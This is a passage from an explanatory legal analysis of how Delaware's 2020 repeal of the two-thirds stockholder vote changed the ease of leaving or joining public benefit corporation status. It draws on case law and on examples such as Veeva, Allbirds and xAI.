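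Fisch and Davidoff Solomon also read the charters of 13 Delaware PBCs, including all three that were then listed, and found most of the stated benefits too vague to enforce. The insurer Lemonade, for instance, promised to become "the world's most loved insurance company". Only MPower's commitment to lend to students from low-income backgrounds seemed to them objectively measurable. A company with a vague stated benefit can move far from its original mission without amending its charter, and requiring a shareholder vote to give up PBC status would not prevent that, however high the threshold.

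This suggests that the old two-thirds rule had protected less than it appeared to. But when stockholders disagreed, it allowed a committed group with just over a third of the votes to keep a company in PBC status against the wishes of everyone else. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon mostly treated stockholders as a single body with a shared interest in returns, which is more realistic for a large listed company than for a private one whose founder still owns 40%.

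Other writers in 2020 focused more on getting companies to become PBCs. In April, Leo Strine, a former chief justice of Delaware, and the law professor Dorothy Lund suggested that the government could require large companies to become PBCs in return for pandemic bailouts. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon replied that this would change little at a company whose stockholders were not committed to a social purpose. The lower exit vote strengthens their reply, because such a company could leave with a simple majority as soon as the government's conditions allowed it.

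Alexander, in a 2020 article that Fisch and Davidoff Solomon quote, worried that a voluntary form could not solve problems such as environmental damage if most companies never chose it. Someone with that concern might accept an easier exit if it led many more companies to adopt the form. The law firms gave reasons to expect that it would, but none had evidence of how many companies had stayed out because of the exit vote.

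The case for easing exit is weakest for companies that were already PBCs. Their investors had bought shares when the law required two-thirds approval to leave, and had little reason to write the same requirement into the charter. On July 16, 2020, they lost that protection without a vote, unless their charter contained it. A company could restore the two-thirds requirement by amending its charter, but only if the board proposed it and a majority agreed. Delaware could have kept the requirement for existing PBCs, as it kept the appraisal right for mergers already agreed.

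## How much easier leaving became

If the board of a PBC with 1,000 voting shares, each carrying one vote, proposes deleting the stated benefit from the charter, the proposal needs 501 votes to pass, down from 667 until July 2020.

| | Two-thirds vote (to July 2020) | Majority vote (since) |
|---|---|---|
| Votes needed to leave | 667 | 501 |
| Blocking stake | 334 | 500 |
| If 800 shares vote: share of votes cast needed | 83% | 63% |
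| If 800 shares vote: votes against that defeat the proposal | 134 | 300 |
| Votes a holder of 550 shares needs from others | 117 | 0 |

In a company with 1,000 voting shares, the change most weakened holders of 334 to 499 shares. A founder with 400 shares could previously keep the company a PBC against everyone else's wishes. Now that founder also needs the owners of another 100 shares to vote no or not vote.

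Unvoted shares count against an exit because leaving requires a majority of all outstanding shares. If 200 of a company's 1,000 shares go unvoted, an investor with 300 can defeat the proposal alone. Many public companies find it hard to reach that majority because small holders have little reason to vote and brokerage firms often decline to vote for them, according to Richards, Layton & Finger's *2023 Proposed Amendments to the General Corporation Law* (2023). Delaware relaxed the rule in 2023 for some changes to the number of shares, but not for changes to PBC status. At a private company with a dozen stockholders, few shares are likely to go unvoted.

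A founder with 55% of the votes gained the most freedom. Under the old rule, a founder with 550 of 1,000 shares needed the votes of 117 of the other 450, or about one in four. If only 250 of those 450 voted, the founder needed almost half of the 250. The founder can now end the company's public benefit status without any other votes, and can still block that change alone.

Such a founder may not need a meeting. Unless the charter forbids it, stockholders with enough votes can approve an amendment by signing a written consent. Richards, Layton & Finger notes that the company doesn't have to warn the other stockholders beforehand and need only tell them promptly afterwards. If the board cooperates, the owners of the other 450 shares might not learn that their company had stopped being a PBC until after it happened.

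### Rewriting the stated benefit

Shareholders can also change the stated benefit with the same 501 votes, down from 667, while the company remains a PBC. This is a smaller change than leaving because the balancing duty still applies. But it lets a majority drop an expensive promise without the publicity of giving up PBC status, and the company can keep "PBC" in its name.

Some companies can change direction without a shareholder vote. Laureate Education's charter, one of those Fisch and Davidoff Solomon collected, promises to benefit society through education programmes that its board may choose from time to time. Vital Farms, a food company, lists "forging an enduring profitable business" among its public benefits. A two-thirds vote would do little to hold either company to a mission. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon recommend benefits that outsiders can measure, such as a net-zero carbon footprint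 or a growing number of loans to minority-owned businesses. The voting threshold matters much more for such promises, because the company would have to amend its charter to drop them.

### Whether the end of appraisal made leaving cheaper

The special appraisal right had applied only to becoming a PBC or merging into one, so repealing it did not make leaving easier. Faegre Drinker's *New Amendments to Delaware General Corporation Law* (2020), a law firm's note to clients, describes the bill as ending appraisal for conversions in both directions, but no special right existed for conversions out of PBC status.

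The repeal made an exit easier to reverse. Under the old rules, a private company with 1,000 voting shares needed 667 votes to come back after leaving, and the holders of up to 333 voting shares could then have demanded cash. Coming back now takes 501 votes, and section 363 no longer requires any payment. A board unsure about leaving therefore has less reason to fear that the decision is permanent.

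### What still stands in the way

A majority of the stockholders cannot end a company's PBC status until the board proposes it. If the directors refuse, the majority has to replace them, which can take time. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon note that Lemonade and Vital Farms have classified boards, whose directors serve staggered terms. If a third of the seats come up each year, a majority normally needs two annual meetings to win control of the board. Requiring a board proposal protects a PBC much better against outside investors than against a founder with 55% of the votes, who has probably already chosen most of the directors.

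A class vote can be a stronger barrier, but the statute seldom requires one for an exit. Delaware's courts read the class-vote rule narrowly, so investors who want a separate vote usually have to negotiate for it. Suppose 200 of the 1,000 shares are preferred stock, and the charter requires a majority of that class to approve any change to the stated benefit. The holders of 100 preferred shares, with a tenth of the company's votes, could then block an exit that everyone else supported.

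The balancing duty also applies to the decision to leave. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon infer that this duty allows a board to refuse an opportunistic conversion that sacrifices the interests of minority stockholders or the public, even if most stockholders want the conversion.

Section 365 does little to restrain a board that wants to give up public benefit status, because it protects almost any informed and disinterested decision, as Vice Chancellor Cook's 2026 ruling on MPower showed. The board could usually point to something the company would gain from leaving, such as easier fundraising. Its main legal task would be to study the effects of leaving properly and record that it had done so.

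Stockholders who think the board failed to do this can sue if they own at least 2% of the stock, or 20 shares in the example. They have reason to sue before the company files the amendment, because a court can more easily stop an exit than undo one. If the founder approved the exit by written consent, the other stockholders may not hear about it until after the filing.

That threshold covers suits to enforce the balancing duty. It probably does not cover an ordinary claim of disloyalty, such as an allegation that a founder pushed the company out of PBC status for private benefit. A stockholder with a single share might be able to bring that claim, which could also lead a court to review the exit more strictly.

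### When a controlling stockholder wants to leave

The Delaware Supreme Court's *Maffei v. Palkon* (2025) is the best guide to how a court would treat an exit favoured by a controlling stockholder, since Cook's ruling did not concern an exit. In 2023 the boards of the travel website Tripadvisor and its parent, Liberty TripAdvisor, decided to convert both companies from Delaware to Nevada corporations. Gregory Maffei held 43% of the parent's votes, and the parent held 56% of Tripadvisor's. The defendants accepted, for the appeal, that Maffei controlled both companies.

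Assuming that Maffei and the parent voted all their shares in favour, only 5.4% of the minority at Tripadvisor and 30.4% at the parent supported the move to Nevada. It passed anyway, because the law required only a majority of all the votes. Two stockholders sued, arguing that Nevada law would protect Maffei and the directors from future lawsuits at the minority's expense. The companies' proxy statements had listed greater protection for directors among the reasons to move.

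The deciding question in the case was how closely a court should examine the decision. Under the business judgment rule, a court presumes that directors acted in good faith and on proper information, and accepts any decision with a rational business purpose. The stricter "entire fairness" standard applies when a controlling stockholder receives a "non-ratable benefit", meaning something valuable that the other stockholders do not share in proportion to their holdings. The defendants must then prove that both the process and the terms were fair to the minority.

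The Court of Chancery found that the stockholders had alleged enough for entire fairness to apply. The Delaware Supreme Court reversed on February 4, 2025, and applied the business judgment rule. It held that the benefit had to be material, and that protection from lawsuits nobody had yet threatened was too speculative to qualify. The companies had acted on what lawyers call a "clear day", when they had no existing claim to escape and no particular deal in view. The judges compared the move to buying liability insurance for directors, which also protects them against future claims and does not normally trigger strict review.

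A founder who holds 55% of a PBC and takes it back to conventional status would probably get the same lenient review. If the exit makes the shares more valuable, the founder gains in proportion to their holding, as does every other stockholder. A minority investor who cared about the mission has lost something, but the test is whether the controlling stockholder received a special benefit. In *Williams v. Geier*, an earlier case that the court discussed, the business judgment rule applied even to a charter amendment that in practice increased the controlling stockholders' power over the company.

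The argument that failed against Tripadvisor would be even weaker against a PBC. When a corporation gives up PBC status, its directors lose the protection of section 365 and the 2% threshold for balancing suits, and they become subject to the *Revlon* duty to seek the best price in a sale. Leaving exposes them to more litigation in these respects, so stockholders challenging the change would have to identify some other private benefit to the directors.

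Suppose a founder has secretly agreed to sell the company to a buyer who wants the stated benefit removed and has promised the founder a lucrative consulting contract. Giving up public benefit status would then be a step towards a sale that pays the founder something the other stockholders do not get. The Delaware Supreme Court left open, in a footnote, whether stricter review could apply if directors or controllers had taken concrete steps towards a breach of duty before changing the company's legal home. An exit timed to escape an existing lawsuit would also not take place on a "clear day". A founder could reduce the risk by leaving the decision to independent directors or giving the other stockholders their own vote, though the statute requires neither.

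A later Chancery ruling shows that *Maffei* has limits. According to the law firm Morris James, the court let a stockholder pursue a claim over a conversion into a limited liability company whose terms waived fiduciary duties. The judge considered how much of the duty of loyalty the waiver removed, whether it covered past or only future conduct, and how far any dispute had developed. A PBC that became a conventional corporation would keep the ordinary duty of loyalty, so the ruling is a greater threat to a company that also tries to abolish its managers' duties when it converts.

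Even a strong claim might not stop the exit. The Court of Chancery refused to block Tripadvisor's move because it thought money would be an adequate remedy. An investor who objects to losing a PBC's mission may have no financial loss to recover, and could argue that only an order stopping the exit would help. But if the exit raised the share price, the investor might struggle to persuade a court that it had caused any legally recognized harm.

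### Other ways out

A company can also drop its stated public benefit through a merger, a sale of its business or a move to another state. The 2020 repeal did not affect every one of these routes.

| Route out of PBC status | Votes needed before July 2020 | Votes needed now | Appraisal for objectors at a private company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charter amendment | 667 | 501 | No |
| Merger paid in a conventional corporation's shares | 667 | 501 | Usually |
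| Merger paid in cash | 501, if the company stayed a PBC until after the deal | 501 | Yes |
| Sale of all the company's assets | 501 | 501 | No, unless the charter grants it |
| Conversion into another state's conventional corporation | Every share | 501, since 2022 | Yes |

In a cash merger, the buyer becomes the only stockholder and can then remove the stated benefit without anyone else's agreement. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon use the ice-cream maker Ben & Jerry's to show how a founder's mission can depend on control. The company was not a PBC when Unilever bought it in 2000, but it had promised 7.5% of its pretax profits to charity, and its founders lacked the votes to stop the sale. They add that Unilever gave the company's foundation only about half a percent of revenue in 2015. That amount would equal 7.5% of profit at a profit margin of just under 7%, so the figure alone doesn't show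 that Unilever gave less than the promised share.

Stockholders who would rather be bought out than remain PBC investors still need the board to agree to a merger. A PBC's directors can refuse a high bid for the sake of the mission more easily than a conventional board can. This is one reason a hostile majority might want the company to give up PBC status before looking for a buyer.

A PBC could always have sold all its assets to a conventional company with a board decision and a majority of the outstanding stock, or 501 votes out of 1,000. Section 271 of the Delaware Code sets those requirements for asset sales, and the old section 363 added nothing to them because it covered only charter amendments and mergers. After the sale, the PBC would hold the proceeds and its charter would be unchanged, but its stated benefit would no longer bind the people running the business.

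Stockholders may get no vote if the company has pledged its assets to a lender. Under the 2023 amendments that Richards, Layton & Finger describes, a lender that enforces its security can sell the assets without stockholder approval. A PBC in financial trouble could lose its whole business this way, whatever its charter requires for an exit.

The law on moving to another state has changed the most. Section 266 lets a Delaware corporation convert into another kind of entity or into another state's corporation. Until 2022, a conversion needed the approval of every share. Delaware then lowered the requirement to a majority, and in 2023 it did the same for moves abroad. Even if the legislature had kept the two-thirds vote for PBCs in 2020, a PBC could have avoided it after the 2022 change by converting, because the old exit rule did not mention conversions.

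Private companies still have a financial reason to avoid converting, because section 262 gives objecting stockholders an appraisal right, which lets them demand the fair value of their shares in cash. If a company has 1,000 shares worth $10,000 each and a conversion passes with 501 votes, holders of the other 499 shares could demand almost $5 million. Richards, Layton & Finger expected the same right to deter many private companies from moving abroad. A company that only wants to drop its stated benefit can avoid this expense by staying in Delaware and amending its charter.

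### Restoring the two-thirds vote in a charter

*Publicly Traded Public Benefit Corporations* (2024) argues that the statute's default rules undermine a PBC's commitment, and that companies have to change those rules in their charters to prevent this. They can make leaving harder with a charter lock, a provision that sets a stricter requirement for a change than the statute does. Section 102(b)(4), in the Delaware Code's *Formation*, allows a charter to require more votes than the statute for any corporate action, whether from the stockholders as a whole, one class of stock, or the directors. A PBC could therefore require 667 votes to leave, or the support of five of its six directors before the proposal reaches stockholders.

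Under section 242(b)(4) of the Delaware Code, if a charter requires a higher vote for some action than the law does, the company can change or remove that requirement only by the same higher vote. Without this rule, holders of a simple majority of the shares could delete a charter's two-thirds requirement for giving up public benefit corporation status and then approve the change themselves.

It is easier for an existing PBC to adopt a clause requiring a two-thirds vote to give up PBC status than to repeal one. With 1,000 voting shares, adopting the clause takes a proposal from the board and 501 votes, while repealing it takes 667 votes. A founder with 550 shares could therefore approve the clause alone, but would need the holders of another 117 shares to repeal it. A founder can use the clause to reassure investors or employees by giving up some power that would be hard to take back.

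A charter clause that requires a two-thirds vote only to "amend" the stated benefit may not cover a merger that replaces the charter, as the 1998 *Avatex* decision suggests. A thorough clause would explicitly require that vote for charter amendments, conversions, moves abroad, asset sales, and mergers with any form of payment.

Investors cannot rely on the legislature to fill gaps in their charter protections. When Delaware made moves abroad easier in 2023, it provided that existing charter restrictions on mergers would normally apply to such moves too, but only for companies incorporated before August 1 of that year. Richards, Layton & Finger warned that later investors would have to negotiate for an express veto over these moves.

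Issuing new shares can also weaken a clause that requires a two-thirds vote to stop being a public benefit corporation. Suppose a group holds 334 of a company's 1,000 voting shares, enough to block the change, and the company then issues 500 new voting shares to investors who want to give up the status. The change now needs 1,000 of 1,500 votes, so blocking it takes 501, and the group is 167 short. To keep its veto, the group needs a right to buy part of any new issue or a separate vote for its own class of stock.

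### The objection that leaving was always cheap

One objection is that the number of votes needed to abandon a PBC's mission hardly matters if nobody can make the company pursue it. Most of the support for this objection comes from Fisch and Davidoff Solomon. The stockholders with large enough stakes to sue a listed PBC are often investment institutions, whose duties to their own investors make them unlikely to sue for more public benefit at the expense of profit. Any remedy would probably be a court order rather than damages.

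Outsiders may also find it hard to tell whether a company is pursuing its stated benefit. Fisch and Davidoff Solomon cite an early study in which only 8% to 10% of benefit corporations met their states' reporting requirements, and another in which one of 697 Nevada companies had posted the required report on its website. These figures do not measure compliance in Delaware, where a PBC can share its report only with its stockholders. But they suggest that a company could neglect its stated benefit for years without much risk, and would gain little by formally giving up its PBC status.

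McDonnell (2025), a law professor, largely agrees in *Unbecoming Public Benefit Corporations* that the duties are weak. The paper reviews a book by Michael Dorff, who also thinks lawsuits to enforce a benefit corporation's mission will probably fail. In McDonnell's view, founders who would sacrifice some profit for a mission need a way to show investors, employees and customers that they mean it. Agreeing to be sued if they break that promise has little value if the suits are bound to fail.

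PBC status lets directors act for the public benefit, for example by turning down a higher bid from a buyer who would close a valued service, even if no court would force them to. Directors lose this freedom when the company gives up the status, so the exit vote matters most when a board committed to the public benefit faces investors who want more money.

Weak duties also make the vote more important. Judges have to give directors wide discretion in balancing competing interests, but they can easily check whether 667 shares voted in favour. Before 2020, a minority with 334 shares could not make the board pursue the mission well, but it could stop the company from formally giving it up. This veto was one of the few protections that did not depend on a judge's view of the directors' choices.

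To leave formally, the board must also propose giving up a commitment that may have attracted investors and staff, whereas a gradual loss of interest in it can go unnoticed. *The History and Revival of the Corporate Purpose Clause* argues that a purpose written into a charter is relevant to whether directors act in good faith, and helps a benefit corporation create and coordinate commitments. Those commitments depend on people expecting the clause to last. An employee has more reason to accept lower pay for the sake of the mission if a bare majority cannot delete the clause.

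To address the weakness of the duties, Dorff would increase the number of benefit corporations first and strengthen enforcement later. McDonnell would strengthen enforcement now, and would not mind if that drove away founders and investors who mainly want profit. McDonnell was writing about enforcement in general, but the same reasoning counts against the claim that an easier exit is worthwhile because it attracts more companies. Companies that join because they can leave easily may weaken the benefit corporation label for those that intend to stay.

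Fisch and Davidoff Solomon write that the 2020 amendments made their concerns worse, since a majority can now abandon the social purpose at the expense of other stockholders and of people who dealt with the company because of that purpose. They propose a stricter form of public benefit corporation, with a measurable purpose and "meaningful limitations" on converting back. When they wrote in 2021, they had not yet seen a company use the easier exit rule.

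## What companies did after 2020

Supporters of the repeal expected more companies to become PBCs, and critics feared that existing PBCs would give up that status once it was easier to do so. Most of the evidence comes from listed companies, which must send stockholders a proxy statement explaining each proposal and then publish the result of the vote.

### Veeva Systems becomes a PBC

Veeva Systems, which makes cloud software for drug companies, was the first listed company to convert. Its stockholders approved the change on January 13, 2021, six months after the repeal, and it took effect on February 1, according to Veeva Systems' *Veeva Becomes First Public Company to Convert to a Public Benefit Corporation* (2021). The company's stated benefit is to help make the industries it serves more productive and to create good jobs where it operates.

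In Veeva Systems' *Proxy Statement* (2020), the board gave mainly commercial reasons for becoming a public benefit corporation. Drug companies may depend on Veeva's software for decades, and the board thought they would be more willing to do so if Veeva had a legal duty to consider its customers. It also hoped to recruit better staff, attract funds that look for responsibly run companies, and gain credibility with regulators.

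The board reassured stockholders that it expected no change to its financial targets and that the balancing duty would not require it to sacrifice shareholder value over the long term. But it also warned that PBC directors could turn down the highest bid for the company, that holders of $2 million of stock could sue over that duty, and that reporting would take some extra money and staff.

The proposal needed a majority of the outstanding votes. Peter Gassner, Veeva's founder and chief executive, held about 46% of them, so with his support it needed only about another 4%. The table compares the votes needed with the result in Veeva Systems' *Form 8-K* (2021), assuming that Gassner voted in favour, as the company expected.

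| | Votes in favour | Share of all votes | Share of the votes Gassner did not hold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Needed under the majority rule | 143.7 million | Just over 50% | 7% |
| Needed under the old two-thirds rule | 191.5 million | 67% | 38% |
| Cast in January 2021 | 255.7 million | 89% | 80% |

The conversion would therefore have passed easily under the two-thirds rule. It would have failed under the original 2013 rule, which required 90% of each class of stock. Veeva has two classes, and if 89% of the combined votes were in favour, at least one class must have fallen short of 90%. The 2013 rule would have blocked the conversion because a tenth of the votes went unused, even though only about 1% of the votes cast were against it.

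Cooley PubCo (2021), a law firm's blog, concluded that Veeva had not needed the 2020 amendments. The vote would have passed under the old rule too, but the board did not know that when it called the meeting. It needed only one in fourteen of the votes that Gassner, the chief executive, did not hold, whereas the old rule would have required more than a third of them, with every unreturned ballot counting as a no. A board that wants to avoid a public defeat is more likely to call a vote when its chief executive already holds almost enough votes to win it.

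House Bill 341's new rule on directors who own stock may also have helped, since Gassner was both a director and the largest stockholder. The board explained the rule in the proxy statement.

*Veeva Systems converts to a public benefit corporation* (Outsourcing-Pharma, 2021) reported that a Veeva executive named Shawah dated the start of the company's conversion process to 2014, when the 90% rule was in force. From August 2015 Veeva could have converted with a two-thirds vote and, because it was listed, without paying for appraisal, but it did not try for five years. Wilson Sonsini (2020), the law firm that advised Veeva, wrote that in September 2020, two months after the repeal, the company formed a board committee to explore conversion. The repeal may have prompted that step, but so may the pandemic, which had drawn attention to Veeva's part in keeping clinical trials going.

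### United Therapeutics follows

United Therapeutics, a biotechnology company worth more than $9 billion, converted to a PBC on September 30, 2021. In 2015 it had formed a PBC subsidiary to address the shortage of organs for transplant. The old conversion rules had not applied to the subsidiary because it was a new company.

United Therapeutics told stockholders in its *Schedule 14A* (2021) that six years of running a subsidiary as a public benefit corporation (PBC) had convinced it to convert the parent company too. It also cited Veeva's conversion as a sign that investors were coming to accept PBCs. Its other reasons, which were similar to Veeva's, were recruitment, credibility with regulators, and access to investors who screen companies on environmental and social grounds.

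United Therapeutics' *Form 8-K* (2021) reports 34.3 million votes for conversion, 3.6 million against and 0.7 million abstentions. Excluding abstentions, about 9% of votes were against, compared with 1% at Veeva. Some of that opposition may have come from investors who hoped for a takeover. United Therapeutics had warned that conversion could make it less attractive as a takeover target and as an investment for some activists and hedge funds.

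The company needed approval from holders of a majority of its outstanding shares. The same votes would have met the old two-thirds rule if it had fewer than about 51.5 million shares outstanding, that is, unless more than a quarter of the shares went unvoted. Only a tenth went unvoted at Veeva, so the repeal probably did not change this result either.

The comfortable wins at Veeva and United Therapeutics are weak evidence of how the repeal affected the companies it was most likely to help. Boards seldom call a special meeting that they expect to lose, so a board that could count on only 55% of the stock had no reason to propose conversion before July 2020, but might have done so afterwards. The clearest sign of a direct effect would be a conversion that won more than half of the outstanding votes but less than two-thirds. Veeva's vote did not fall in that range, and United Therapeutics'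 almost certainly did not.

### Stockholders ask large companies to convert

Some of the pressure to convert came from stockholders. Under federal rules, an investor with a modest holding can put a proposal on the ballot at a listed company's annual meeting. Most such proposals are only requests, so even if a majority votes in favor, the board still decides whether to propose a charter amendment.

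Fisch's *Purpose Proposals* traces the PBC proposals to November 2019, when Harrington Investments, a stockholder in Wells Fargo, asked the bank to study becoming a PBC or adopting a similar purpose. Wells Fargo hired Richards, Layton & Finger, which advised against it. The firm wrote that the bank could already consider the interests of people other than stockholders, that the form was new and uncertain, and that conversion needed a two-thirds vote and gave dissenting stockholders an appraisal right. The appraisal point was weak for a listed bank, because most holders of listed stock had lost that right in 2015.

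House Bill 341 removed both obstacles the following summer. Fisch attributes stockholders' greater ambition to the repeal, Veeva's conversion, and the successful stock market listings of Lemonade and Vital Farms as PBCs. In the 2020 season, stockholders had mostly asked for reports on how companies would carry out the Business Roundtable's statement. In 2021 they asked boards to take the steps needed to convert.

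Fifteen of these conversion proposals went to a vote in 2021 and won an average of 3.3% of the votes. Support ranged from 1% at Facebook to 11.8% at Yelp, and the average without Yelp was 2.7%. By comparison, environmental proposals that season averaged more than 39%, and social proposals 33%. At the four companies where stockholders voted in both years, support fell when the request changed from reporting or oversight to conversion.

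| | 2020: proposal on the Business Roundtable statement | 2021: proposal to become a PBC |
|---|---|---|
| Bank of America | 10% | 2.6% |
| Citigroup | 6.9% | 2.5% |
| Goldman Sachs | 5.8% | 2% |
| BlackRock | 3.9% | 2.4% |

All fifteen boards recommended voting against the proposals. Faegre Drinker's *Shareholder Proposals Requesting Conversion to Public Benefit Corporations* (2021) groups their objections into three: the company already looked after interests other than stockholders', the PBC was new and untested, and converting would cost too much. Twelve of the fifteen companies had signed the Business Roundtable's statement. The proposals' sponsors argued that a conventional corporation could not honor the statement whenever stockholders' interests conflicted with other people's.

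Wells Fargo is the most useful case because its lawyers had cited the old conversion rules before the repeal. In 2021 the bank opposed conversion again, although the repeal had removed two of its reasons for refusing. Faegre Drinker notes that the bank relied on its earlier study, including the argument that its existing form was flexible enough. Only 3% of the votes favoured converting. For Wells Fargo at least, the two-thirds vote requirement does not seem to have been the deciding factor.

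Veeva's stockholders almost unanimously supported the kind of change that stockholders elsewhere rejected by about 97% to 3%. The most obvious of the many differences between the companies is that Veeva's board was in favour. Fisch reports that large institutional investors did not support the 2021 proposals, and that neither of the two main firms advising investors on how to vote recommended them. Only the board can start a charter amendment, which the repeal did not change, so an unwilling board was a much bigger obstacle than the size of the required vote.

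Fisch also criticizes the sponsors for arguing that PBC status would let companies give up profit for the sake of others, and that it would be good for stockholders, without explaining how a board should choose when the two conflicted. The Shareholder Commons, a nonprofit behind many of the proposals, argued that diversified investors had a reason to accept lower profit at one company, because they bear the costs it imposes on the rest of the economy. Few diversified institutions voted for the proposals.

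Fisch had earlier criticized PBCs for promising vague benefits. Later in 2021, Fox stockholders proposed a more specific one, asking the company to become a PBC and commit to giving viewers an accurate understanding of current events. The proposal won 1.1% of the vote.

### The number of listed PBCs

The number of listed PBCs rose after the repeal. Cooley PubCo counted three in its last tally before Veeva's conversion. By August 2021, Faegre Drinker counted ten that reported to the Securities and Exchange Commission, all of them Delaware companies: Amalgamated Financial, AppHarvest, Broadway Financial, Coursera, Laureate Education, Lemonade, Sustainable Development Acquisition I, Veeva, Vital Farms and Zymergen. United Therapeutics joined them the next month. These are law firms' tallies rather than official statistics, and the two firms may have counted differently.

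Even if the figures are exact, they do not show that the repeal caused the rise. A company that formed as a PBC and later went public never needed a conversion vote, so it would have added to the count under either voting rule. Listings of all kinds were also unusually common in 2020 and 2021. A fair test would look only at companies that converted and count how many did so with less than two-thirds of the stock in favor.

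The repeal came with stronger protection for directors, which alone could have attracted companies. At the same time, investors were putting more money into funds that screen for social and environmental conduct, and both Veeva and United Therapeutics mentioned those funds to their stockholders. Veeva's success then encouraged United Therapeutics. The repeal may therefore have had an indirect effect, which vote counts would not show, on United Therapeutics' conversion if it helped persuade Veeva's board to convert first.

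Researchers could compare Delaware with states that kept a higher voting threshold. Faegre Drinker notes that most states with benefit corporation laws still required a supermajority, typically two-thirds, in 2021. The comparison would have to use private companies, because every listed company in the firm's count was incorporated in Delaware. It would also have to account for Delaware's other attractions, such as its lighter reporting rules.

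### What the converted companies' charters require for an exit

A company converting to a PBC could write the two-thirds vote back into its charter to reassure people about its mission, but neither Veeva nor United Therapeutics did. Veeva's amendment added a statement that the company was a PBC, its stated benefit and a description of the balancing duty. United Therapeutics added only the first two. Adding these provisions required a majority of the outstanding votes, and because neither company set a higher threshold for removing them, the same majority can remove them.

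At the same meeting, Veeva asked stockholders to replace the three-year terms of its classified board with annual elections. Its charter required two-thirds of the outstanding votes for that change, a higher threshold than for converting to a public benefit corporation. Since 89% of the votes favoured conversion, the company could almost certainly also have adopted a rule requiring a two-thirds vote to give up public benefit status.

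For now, Gassner's stake provides much of the protection that a two-thirds requirement would. If 90% of the votes are cast, as in January 2021, and Gassner casts 46% against an exit, at most 44% can be in favour. But this protection depends on one person's shares and opinions. A two-thirds requirement would have kept it in place until Gassner's holding fell below a third of the votes, and would have given other stockholders some protection if Gassner wanted to leave.

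Ending the classified board also made an exit easier. The board has to propose any exit, and a majority of Veeva's stockholders can now win control of it at one annual meeting instead of two. United Therapeutics was making the same change in stages, and under its charter all its directors would stand for election together in 2023. Investors generally like annual elections, and Veeva's board presented them as normal for a mature public company. But they leave the stated benefit more exposed if stockholders change their minds.

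Veeva promised more reporting than the statute requires. Its board expected to publish a report every year. It planned to put these commitments in the bylaws, which the board could amend without a stockholder vote, so they would be easier to withdraw than the stated public benefit.

Companies that were PBCs before they went public may have made different choices. Founders and early investors can agree on a two-thirds clause before outside stockholders have a say, and people who start a company around a mission may care more about protecting it. A mature company that converts needs its existing investors' approval, and a clause that makes the conversion hard to reverse gives them another reason to refuse.

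### Allbirds asks to leave

Listed companies did not rush to give up public benefit corporation status after the repeal. Laureate Education, Lemonade and Vital Farms, whose charters Fisch and Davidoff Solomon had found vague, were all still on Faegre Drinker's list thirteen months after the signing. That vagueness may be part of the reason, since a company whose charter already lets it do almost anything gains little by amending it.

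In 2026, the shoe company Allbirds asked its stockholders to end its status as a public benefit corporation. It had built its brand on wool sneakers and concern for the environment, and its stated benefit was environmental conservation. On March 29 it agreed to sell its footwear business, which was losing money. Fortune (2026) reported that in April the company announced $50 million in financing to become a provider of computing power for AI and asked stockholders to remove the references to environmental conservation from its charter.

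Allbirds' *Proxy Statement for the Special Meeting of Stockholders* (2026) set the meeting for June 3. Quartr's *Allbirds (BIRD) AGM 2026 summary* (2026) gives the sale of the shoe business as the reason for dropping PBC status. That makes some sense, since the company was giving up the products through which it had pursued its public benefit, but the commitment covered the whole company and would have applied to its new computing business too. Data centres use a great deal of electricity, and the directors would have had to weigh that against the environmental conservation purpose in the company's charter.

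Allbirds (2026) reported about 26.9 million votes for the sale and 28,059 against. Two weeks after the vote, the company renamed itself Smartbird. *Allbirds renames itself Smartbird in AI pivot* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had by then doubled its financing to $100 million and hired a new chief executive, but had no customers or data centres.

Delaware law required a majority of the outstanding votes to approve the charter amendment, unless the company's charter required more. If the amendment drew the same support as the sale, it met the majority rule as long as the company had fewer than about 53.8 million votes outstanding. It would have met the old two-thirds rule with fewer than about 40.3 million. Repealing the two-thirds rule could therefore have changed the outcome only if the total was between those figures. Opposition was so small that the number of stockholders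 who didn't vote would have determined whether the two rules gave different results.

Even under the old rule, a committed minority could not have kept the shoe business inside a PBC, because the two-thirds vote never covered asset sales. But holders of just over a third of the votes could have blocked the amendment, leaving the computing company with an environmental purpose it no longer wanted. They might have used that power to bargain for, say, a commitment to clean electricity, though hardly any Allbirds stockholders seem to have wanted to.

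A PBC can also lose its status when a conventional corporation buys it, and these exits are easy to miss. Stockholders vote on the merger and may never see a separate proposal to end the status, so a search of proxy statements for such proposals would miss the deal. A count of listed PBCs would show one fewer company but not why. The old two-thirds vote applied to mergers in which stockholders received a conventional corporation's shares, so some acquisitions since 2020 may have passed only because that requirement was repealed. Finding them would require checking the vote on every purchase of a PBC.

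Private companies are harder still to study. A private PBC files its amended charter with the state, but it does not have to publish how many stockholders agreed or why, and a founder with a majority can approve the change by written consent. The AI company xAI gave up benefit status while it was private, though under Nevada's law rather than Delaware's. The repeal should have mattered most to private companies, because their boards had faced the threat of appraisal when converting, and their founders and investors often hold minority stakes large enough to block a company from giving up benefit status under the old rule but not under the new one.

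## xAI: leaving benefit status in Nevada

xAI, the company Elon Musk founded in 2023 to build advanced AI models, is the only frontier AI developer known to have given up benefit status. It was a Nevada corporation at the time, so neither Delaware's old rules nor its new ones applied. Nevada still has the kind of two-thirds vote that Delaware repealed, in a stricter form, and xAI left anyway.

### From formation to exit

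X.AI Corp. was formed on March 9, 2023, according to Nevada's online business portal. CNBC's Lora Kolodny reported that Musk incorporated it as a public benefit corporation, committing it to regular disclosures about its non-financial goals (quoted in 512 Pixels, *xAI No Longer a Public Benefit Corporation*).

A Delaware PBC must name a specific benefit in its charter, but a Nevada "benefit corporation", as the state calls it, does not have to. Under the Nevada Legislature's *Chapter 78B* (2026), every benefit corporation has the purpose of creating "general public benefit", defined as a material positive impact on society and the environment taken as a whole, and may add specific benefits. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported xAI's status soon after the company launched its chatbot Grok in November 2023. The purpose it quoted was almost word for word this statutory definition, which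 applies to all Nevada benefit corporations.

Benefit status required xAI's directors to consider how their decisions affected employees, customers, communities and the environment as well as shareholders, though they could decide how much weight to give each. They could not be made to pay damages if the company failed to create any public benefit.

xAI had ended its benefit status by May 9, 2024, fourteen months after its formation. MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*, which summarizes CNBC's report, cites records filed with Nevada's secretary of state.

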